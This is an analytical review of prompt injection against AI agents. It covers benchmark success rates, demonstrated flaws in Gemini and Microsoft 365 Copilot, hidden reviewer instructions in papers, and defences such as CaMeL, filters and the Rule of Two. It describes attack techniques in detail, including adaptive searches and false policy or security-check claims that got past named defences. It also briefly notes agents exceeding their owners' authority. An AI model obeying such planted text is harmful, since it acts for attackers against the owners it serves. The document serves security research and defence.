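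The best recent result is for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also says that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. But even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no successes about 5% of the time. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of what people will try next year, so the result is better evidence that these attacks rarely succeed than that browser-based prompt injection is solved, as the headline suggests it may be.

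New models have had fewer independent tests. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that had to produce compliance records from synthetic documents containing planted text. The models were not acting as agents. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against GPT-4o, and more than 83% against three small open models. Against Sonnet 5, commands to override its instructions never worked, and attempts to extract data or suppress information worked in 5% of cases or fewer. Other types of planted text must have worked much more often to bring the average to 10.7%.

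Dziemian and colleagues' competition was also open to outsiders. Its 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of their attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its answer didn't reveal the attack to the user.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

Tests on models leave out the rest of the product, which can add weaknesses of its own. The security company Tenable found three flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, all since fixed:

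| Part of Gemini | How an attacker could get in | What the attacker could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist, which helps people manage cloud services | Text planted in logs | The assistant's responses to the person managing the service |
| Search personalisation | Text injected through searches | How Gemini responded to that user |
| Browsing tool | Gemini's own ability to open web pages | The user's saved information and location, which the tool could send out |

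The first flaw is the same kind of weakness that Pasquini and colleagues found in their laboratory systems, but in a product that people were using. The third flaw lets an attacker get data out but not put text in, and an attacker who wanted a user's location would need to do both.

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, combined the two by using an email to deliver the attacker's instructions and an image to send data out. The attacker did not need a password because Copilot already had access to the user's data. The image worked only if the product allowed its address to load, which is closer to an ordinary software flaw. Microsoft could close that route without making the model better at recognising hostile text.

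Researchers found and reported these flaws, so the cases provide limited evidence about harm. Control lasted only as long as each demonstration. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible before the fixes, but not whether anyone else used them or how often they would have worked on ordinary users.

Tenet Security's fake error reports led real agents at more than 100 companies to run its test code. The attack needed no stolen credential, since the key for submitting reports was public. If the code had been malicious, the attacker would have gained whatever access those agents had. This is probably the best evidence that such attacks work outside a laboratory, but it comes from a company that sells protection against them. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many companies received the fake reports.

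### Attacks by people with a motive

In a well-publicised example that Kurakin and colleagues mention, researchers put instructions in their own papers telling any language model that reviewed them to give a favourable review. They needed no software flaw or stolen password, because the reviewer had to read the paper. If a human reviewer had handed the work to a model and the model obeyed, the researchers would have gained a reviewer's influence over whether the paper was published, which would meet the definition of a partial takeover. The decision to publish would stand even if that influence lasted for only one review.

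The example shows that people outside security research have a reason to try this and know how, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Kurakin and colleagues say only that a model might follow the instructions, and a favourable review may reflect the quality of the paper. To tell whether the hidden text affected the review, an editor would have to run the same model on the paper with that text removed and compare the results.

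More serious attacks are also hard to trace to their cause. An owner who finds an unexplained payment may blame a stolen password or an ordinary mistake by the agent, and the text that caused the payment may be on a web page that has since changed. Gray Swan argues that concealment makes large-scale damage possible, because users can't protect themselves from an attack they don't see. Gray Swan sells monitoring, but its competition supports the basic point, since people did find ways to hide attacks from the user.

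Few successful attacks may become public. Suppose 10,000 agents read a planted text and 1% obey it, giving 100 successful attacks. If one owner in ten works out what happened, and one in ten of those publishes an account, there would be one public case. Other guesses could easily give zero or 50. Estimating the number of attacks from published cases therefore requires knowing how often owners notice and report them.

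High success rates in tests do not mean that many attacks are taking place. An attacker has to find an agent that will read the planted text and has useful permissions, and may have an easier option, such as sending a fake invoice to a person. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, the text was already where the agent would read it. A real attacker's overall chance of success is the chance that a suitable agent reads the text multiplied by the chance that it then complies, and the published rates measure only the chance that it complies.

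Agents also got into real organisations' systems in 2026 without being directed by text from an outsider. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes examples. This is a different problem because no outsider gained control.

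## Which defences break the chain, and what each leaves open

A planted text can be stopped at several points before it does harm. The agent's program may reject it because of its sender or contents. The model may read it and still carry on with the owner's task. If the model complies, the program may block the tool call or ask the owner to approve it. Developers built most of these defences to stop false orders, and many do much less against a false claim of authority or false evidence.

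### Checks on who sent a message

Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as proof of authority. A useful identity check ties a message to the owner through something an impostor can't copy, such as a permanent account ID or a digital signature made with a key only the owner holds.

Doug and Mira learned nothing by asking Andy's account whether it was still Andy. They could have asked for a signature from a key on Andy's own device. Suppose Andy could always provide one, and a thief with his passwords could do so 1% of the time. By the formula used earlier for their case, a valid signature would then have lowered the probability of theft from 5% to about 0.05%.

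The program around the model should check whether the owner authorised an action. If it only adds a line to the context saying that the sender is the owner, an outsider can try to forge that line, as Choi and colleagues did with senders and maintainers. It is safer for the program to block certain actions, such as replacing the agent's operating instructions, until the owner has signed a request for that particular change.

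A check like this would have stopped the false Chris. It does little about web pages, product reviews and server logs, which mostly come from people whose identity the agent has no reason to know. It also shows only who sent a message, not whether the message is true. Seymour Cash did hear about the board meeting from Claudius, but the meeting was invented.

### Filters on incoming text

A filter examines outside text before the agent acts on it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* lists signs a filter can look for, including commands, markers that imitate the end of the data, invisible characters and sudden changes to a document that agents often retrieve. It also recommends checking that each tool result has the expected format. If a field should contain only "true" or "false", a program can reject anything else, so the field can't carry a command. An email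 body has no such format, so a filter has to judge its wording.

Most of these signs suggest that a text contains an instruction. A false account number contains no instruction, and a false diagnosis can read like any other technical note, so filters missed nearly all of the forged data and false diagnoses described earlier.

Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 messages that reach an agent are attacks, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless messages. It will catch nine attacks and flag about 100 harmless messages, so only about 8% of the messages it flags will be attacks. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more of the owner's legitimate mail.

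### Training that ranks instructions by source

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's rules come first, then the user's request, and instructions in a tool result carry no authority. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. Some methods also reserve a separate part of the input for data and train the model to ignore any instructions there.

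Early versions of this ranking were weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which known attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini about 70% of the time despite its training. The best recent models do far better, with low attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark. But the ranking applies only to instructions, so it gives the model no reason to doubt an account number or a log entry that the owner has asked it to use. Choi and colleagues suggest also training models to separate trusted from untrusted data.

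A model also can't follow a high-ranking instruction that has dropped out of its context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that compress long contexts kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. Extracting the constraints before compression and storing them separately preserved most of them. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study of the rule files that developers write for agents. In that study, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the program, so they protected the owner only as long as the model read and obeyed them.

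### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers usually test filters and training on a fixed collection of attacks, many of them older than the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and other organisations, tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The automated attacks all worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed some texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to write the next batch. The table covers the defences against prompt injection for which the paper gives an attack success rate.

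| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The program repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training to ignore orders in the data | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training to ignore orders in the data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters that look for injected text | Over 90% each |
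| PIGuard | A filter that looks for injected text | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for Meta SecAlign.

Many of the successful texts contained a false claim that made the attacker's order look reasonable. One that got past Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the agent was still trying to carry it out. A text that got past Protect AI's filter claimed that company policy required deleting a certain file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A filter can't distinguish such an attack from a real policy without information about the company's policies.

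MELON checks what a text makes the agent do, rather than how it is worded. It runs the agent normally, then runs it again with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material, not the user. Attackers who knew this added an instruction to behave innocently if the task was to write a summary. Even without that trick, MELON would probably miss a false account number in the material. The agent makes a payment only when the owner asks for one, so the second run would contain no payment to compare.

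Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attackers could also try many times and see how suspicious the filters rated each text, advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

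These defences fail partly because training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to recognise that set. Nasr and colleagues report that in image recognition, only training against attacks that kept adapting to the model gave meaningful protection. Some developers now train language models in a similar way. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a 2026 system in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other.

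Kurakin and colleagues' tests on Gemini 4 Argon showed that even the best models still give way to a persistent attacker, but that hiding a model's written reasoning is an easy way to make attacks harder. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Argon withstood up to 150 attempts in every scenario if its reasoning was hidden, and in 92% of scenarios if the attacker could read it. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the target, the figures were 73% with its reasoning hidden and 61% with it visible.

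### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Filters and training are meant to stop the model from complying. Other defences assume that it will sometimes comply, and limit what can happen when it does. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best known of these. It uses two models. A planning model sees the owner's request but no outside data, and writes a short program of tool calls. A reading model extracts information from outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

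Suppose the owner writes, "Pay today's invoice from Northgate." The planning model might produce this program:

1. Find today's email from Northgate's billing address.
2. Ask the reading model for the amount and the account number.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

The program depends only on the instructions I, and outside text can affect only the values the program uses. If the invoice also contains an order to forward the owner's mailbox to a stranger, that order may completely mislead the reading model. But the reading model can't send mail, and the program has no step that forwards anything, so the order fails.

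The interpreter also keeps a record for every value. Let S(v) be the set of sources that a value v came from, and R(v) the set of people who may see it. If the program computes v from x and y, then

S(v) = S(x) ∪ S(y) and R(v) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

A value computed from x and y keeps the sources of both, and only people allowed to see both may see it. For example, if the program combines a salary file that only the personnel department may read with a public web page, only the personnel department may see the result. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the recorded sources and permissions against rules, such as one that account numbers for payments must come from the owner's list of suppliers.

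Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, blocked every attack it covers in AgentDojo. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for o3 without CaMeL. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

The guarantee depends on keeping outsiders' text out of the planning model's input. An agent like OpenClaw, which loads files it can edit, could break this condition by saving a planted rule among its instructions. A user can also break it by pasting a stranger's text into a request.

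### False content in a correct plan

The program above will pay whatever account number the reading model returns. If the attacker has put a false number in the invoice, the program carries out every step the owner wanted: it finds the right email, extracts the account number and makes the payment, but the money goes to the attacker. Some of Choi and colleagues' data injections got past CaMeL this way when it had no rules about where values could come from.

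The rule about the list of suppliers would stop the false number. It would also stop the payment if Northgate had really changed banks, and the owner would then have to confirm the new account. Rules about sources cannot establish whether Northgate delivered the goods or charged the right price. The record correctly shows that the amount came from Northgate's invoice, even if the invoice is wrong.

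Outside text can also affect whether a step happens at all. If the owner asks the agent to pay at once when an invoice is marked urgent, the word "urgent" determines when the agent pays, even if the account and the amount come from trusted records. CaMeL's strict mode treats everything that depends on such a condition as coming from the email. This was the version that stopped every data injection in Choi and colleagues' tests. The drop in completed tasks was much larger than the seven points in CaMeL's original results, but the two tests also used different models, and Choi and colleagues added rules about what could appear in the agent's final answer.

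Private information can also leak without appearing in any message. If a program opens a public web page once for each unpaid invoice, whoever runs that page can count the visits and learn how many invoices are unpaid. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system. In one, the attacker caused an error and learned private information from its effect. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent misleading answers. If the owner asks only for a summary, planted text can still distort it.

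Some tasks have no useful plan until the agent has read something. An agent that repairs a server can't know the remedy before it has seen the logs. A planning model could write "read the logs, then apply the remedy they suggest", but a false diagnosis would become a value in that plan. Narisetty and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an owner asks an agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. They see such tasks, where untrusted text has to influence an action, as the deepest open problem for these designs.

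### Limits on permissions and on the flow of data

Meta's Rule of Two, which the company published in October 2025, is a simpler restriction. It says that in any one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision. The mail assistant that leaked the customer list had all three. Without permission to send anything, it could still have read the attacker's message and searched the files, but would have had no direct way to pass on what it found.

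The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But an agent with two of the properties can still do harm, for example by posting a stranger's false accusation from its owner's public account. Persistent memory is also a problem, because an agent could read a web page and save a note in one session, then use private data and send mail in the next. The second session seems to comply with the rule unless the note is counted as untrusted text.

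Other designs track trust in more detail. Narisetty and colleagues trace them to a model of data integrity that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trusted data becomes less trusted itself, and may no longer change more trusted data. Applied to a whole agent, this would be very restrictive, since reading one web page would prevent it from making payments for the rest of the session. Newer systems therefore label separate pieces of data:

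- FIDES attaches labels for trust and secrecy to messages and tool results, and can replace a result with a variable that the model passes on without reading.
- RTBAS uses a model to judge which earlier data a tool call depends on. It stopped all targeted attacks on AgentDojo and completed about 2% fewer tasks.
- FLOWSEAL checks tool calls to prevent secret data from reaching people who shouldn't have it.
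- IntentCap derives short-lived permissions from the owner's request. A model extracts the relevant details, but fixed rules decide whether to allow the call.

These systems protect against different things. FLOWSEAL enforces secrecy, so it probably wouldn't stop a payment to a false account, which reveals nothing secret. RTBAS relies partly on a model's judgement, and an attacker can try to mislead that model too. All of them also need the initial labels to be correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES, as deployed, treats data with a missing label as trusted.

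Progent limits which tools an agent may use and what details each call may contain. An owner can add it without rebuilding the agent, whereas CaMeL would require a rebuild. Rules about details matter because an agent that may pay suppliers needs the payment tool, and only the account number distinguishes a proper payment from a theft. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could use but did not check the details of each call by default.

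Few adaptive tests of these designs have been run. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small one on Progent, in which a model writes the rules and can relax them as the agent works. They disguised a harmful action as one the owner had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. They used a small Qwen model on three of AgentDojo's task sets and repeated the experiment three times.

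| | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one, although in the banking tasks the success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the disguise may also have made the text less persuasive to the agent. They work for a company that is building such tools. They tried only one attack template, while Nasr and colleagues optimised their attacks over many rounds. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Progent would withstand attacks as strong as those of Nasr and colleagues.

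### Approval by the owner

When a rule blocks a call that a task seems to need, CaMeL and RTBAS prompt the owner to approve or reject it. In principle, the owner can stop a call based on a false order, a forged identity or a false diagnosis, but only with accurate information and enough time to consider it.

The agent often supplies that information, and it may already have accepted the attacker's claim, as it had in Choi and colleagues' attack on code reviews. The developer could have found the malicious code by opening the change, but Choi and colleagues note that this would defeat the purpose of asking an agent to review it. They did not test how many real users would open the change.

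A program, rather than the agent, could write the approval request from the actual tool call and the recorded source of each value. The owner would read that the payment is to an account the agent has never used before, and that the account number came from an email received that morning, instead of just "Pay Northgate's invoice?" This would give the owner a reason to phone Northgate. It would help less with a false diagnosis, because an owner who needs the agent to diagnose a problem may not be able to judge the diagnosis quickly.

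Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests they see too often. If the filter in the earlier example sent all its alerts to the owner, about 100 out of 109 would be false alarms.

The program also has to check that an approval comes from the right person and is used only once. Ash asked for confirmation twice before it reset its email, but it asked the non-owner. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can carry out an approved action several times. They cite a solution that counts how often the agent has used each approval and keeps the count outside the prompt.

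### Notes that keep their source

Shah and Kathrotia's source records help clean up after an attack. They can also keep planted text from taking effect in a later session if the program checks them before the agent acts on a note.

The program has to record each tool result's origin when the tool returns it, because text inside the result can misstate where it came from. In one study, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

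Summaries that mix trusted and untrusted material are hard to assign a trust level. If a summary gets the lowest trust level of its sources, a single web page makes the whole summary untrusted, including the owner's instructions. If it gets the highest, text from the web page is trusted as much as those instructions. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording a source for each claim.

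They tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a fault such as a forged source, a lost constraint or a reused approval. The full system detected 118 of the 120 faults with no false alarms, while a log of tool calls alone detected 20. When the researchers removed the links between each piece of text and its source, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98% to 48%. They designed both the faults and the records, so real attacks would probably be harder to detect. A typical record added only about half a kilobyte and less than a tenth of a millisecond, not counting checks that need a model.

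Correctly recording the source of a claim doesn't establish that the claim is true. If an agent reads on a supplier's website that a part is unsafe and records the website as the source, it still has to check whether the part is unsafe.

### What each defence stops

| Defence | False order | False claim of authority | False evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check outside the model | If the order needs the owner's proof | Yes, if the claim is about who is speaking | No | Honest senders who are wrong, and anonymous sources |
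| Filter on incoming text | Often, if the attack is familiar | Rarely | Rarely | Text that looks ordinary |
| Training that ranks instructions | Usually, in the best models | Sometimes | Little | New attacks and persistent attackers |
| Plan fixed in advance | Yes, if the order would add a step | No | No | False values, and tasks that can't be planned |
| Fixed plan with rules on data | Yes, as above | If a rule covers the forged value | Only if a rule keeps the evidence from affecting the action | Missing rules, leaks and misleading answers |
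| Rule of Two | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Harm that needs only two of the properties |
| Rules on tool calls | If they forbid the call | If they forbid the details | If they forbid the remedy | Harmful use of permitted calls |
| Owner's approval | If the owner notices | If the owner checks the source | If the owner can judge the evidence | Misleading or too frequent requests |
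| Source records for notes | If the order is in a note | If the note lost its source | No | False claims with a correct source |

Combining defences helps most when they fail in different ways. A second filter adds little if the same wording gets past both, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded against combinations of filters. An identity check and a rule on payments have less in common, because an attacker would have to pass as the owner and also get the money into a permitted account. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model's training alone.

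### Whether the problem can be solved

Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural feature of agents. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted by Narisetty and colleagues). *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* goes further, saying that the unpredictability of language models makes guarantees like those for ordinary software "fundamentally unattainable". However, CaMeL's designers claim to guarantee protection against a defined class of attacks.

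These claims are mostly compatible because they are about different things. Write T for the tool calls that a plan and its rules permit. CaMeL's guarantee has the form

for every planted text Dₐ, the calls that the agent makes are in T.

An ordinary program can enforce limits on what a model can do without understanding the text or predicting the model's output. If a model has no access to a payment tool, it can't make a payment, whatever it outputs. The claim that guarantees are unattainable is therefore reasonable for the model alone but too strong for a system that contains one.

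To solve prompt injection completely, a developer would need a stronger guarantee:

for every planted text Dₐ, the agent does only what its owner would want if the owner knew the facts.

Checking the form of a tool call cannot establish whether an invoice is genuine, because a genuine invoice and a false one can lead to identical calls. In this sense, OpenAI's statement is plausible even if CaMeL works exactly as its designers claim. A careful accountant can also pay a convincing false invoice.

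The guarantee also covers only the design, not the code that implements it. Choi and colleagues, for example, found a bug in CaMeL's normal mode. Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in such systems is premature until more researchers have tested them against attackers who know how they work. But programmers can find and fix a bug like this one, whereas a model's tendency to follow persuasive text can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code.

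The practical disagreement is about how much work agents can do under such restrictions. The restrictions suit paying known suppliers, because the owner can specify the steps and permitted accounts in advance, but are a poor fit for investigating a server failure, where the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. Narisetty and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, on which Progent and CaMeL had trouble assigning suitable rules and blocked legitimate work. Loosening the rules can let the agent finish more of these tasks, but it also gives outside text more influence over what the agent does.
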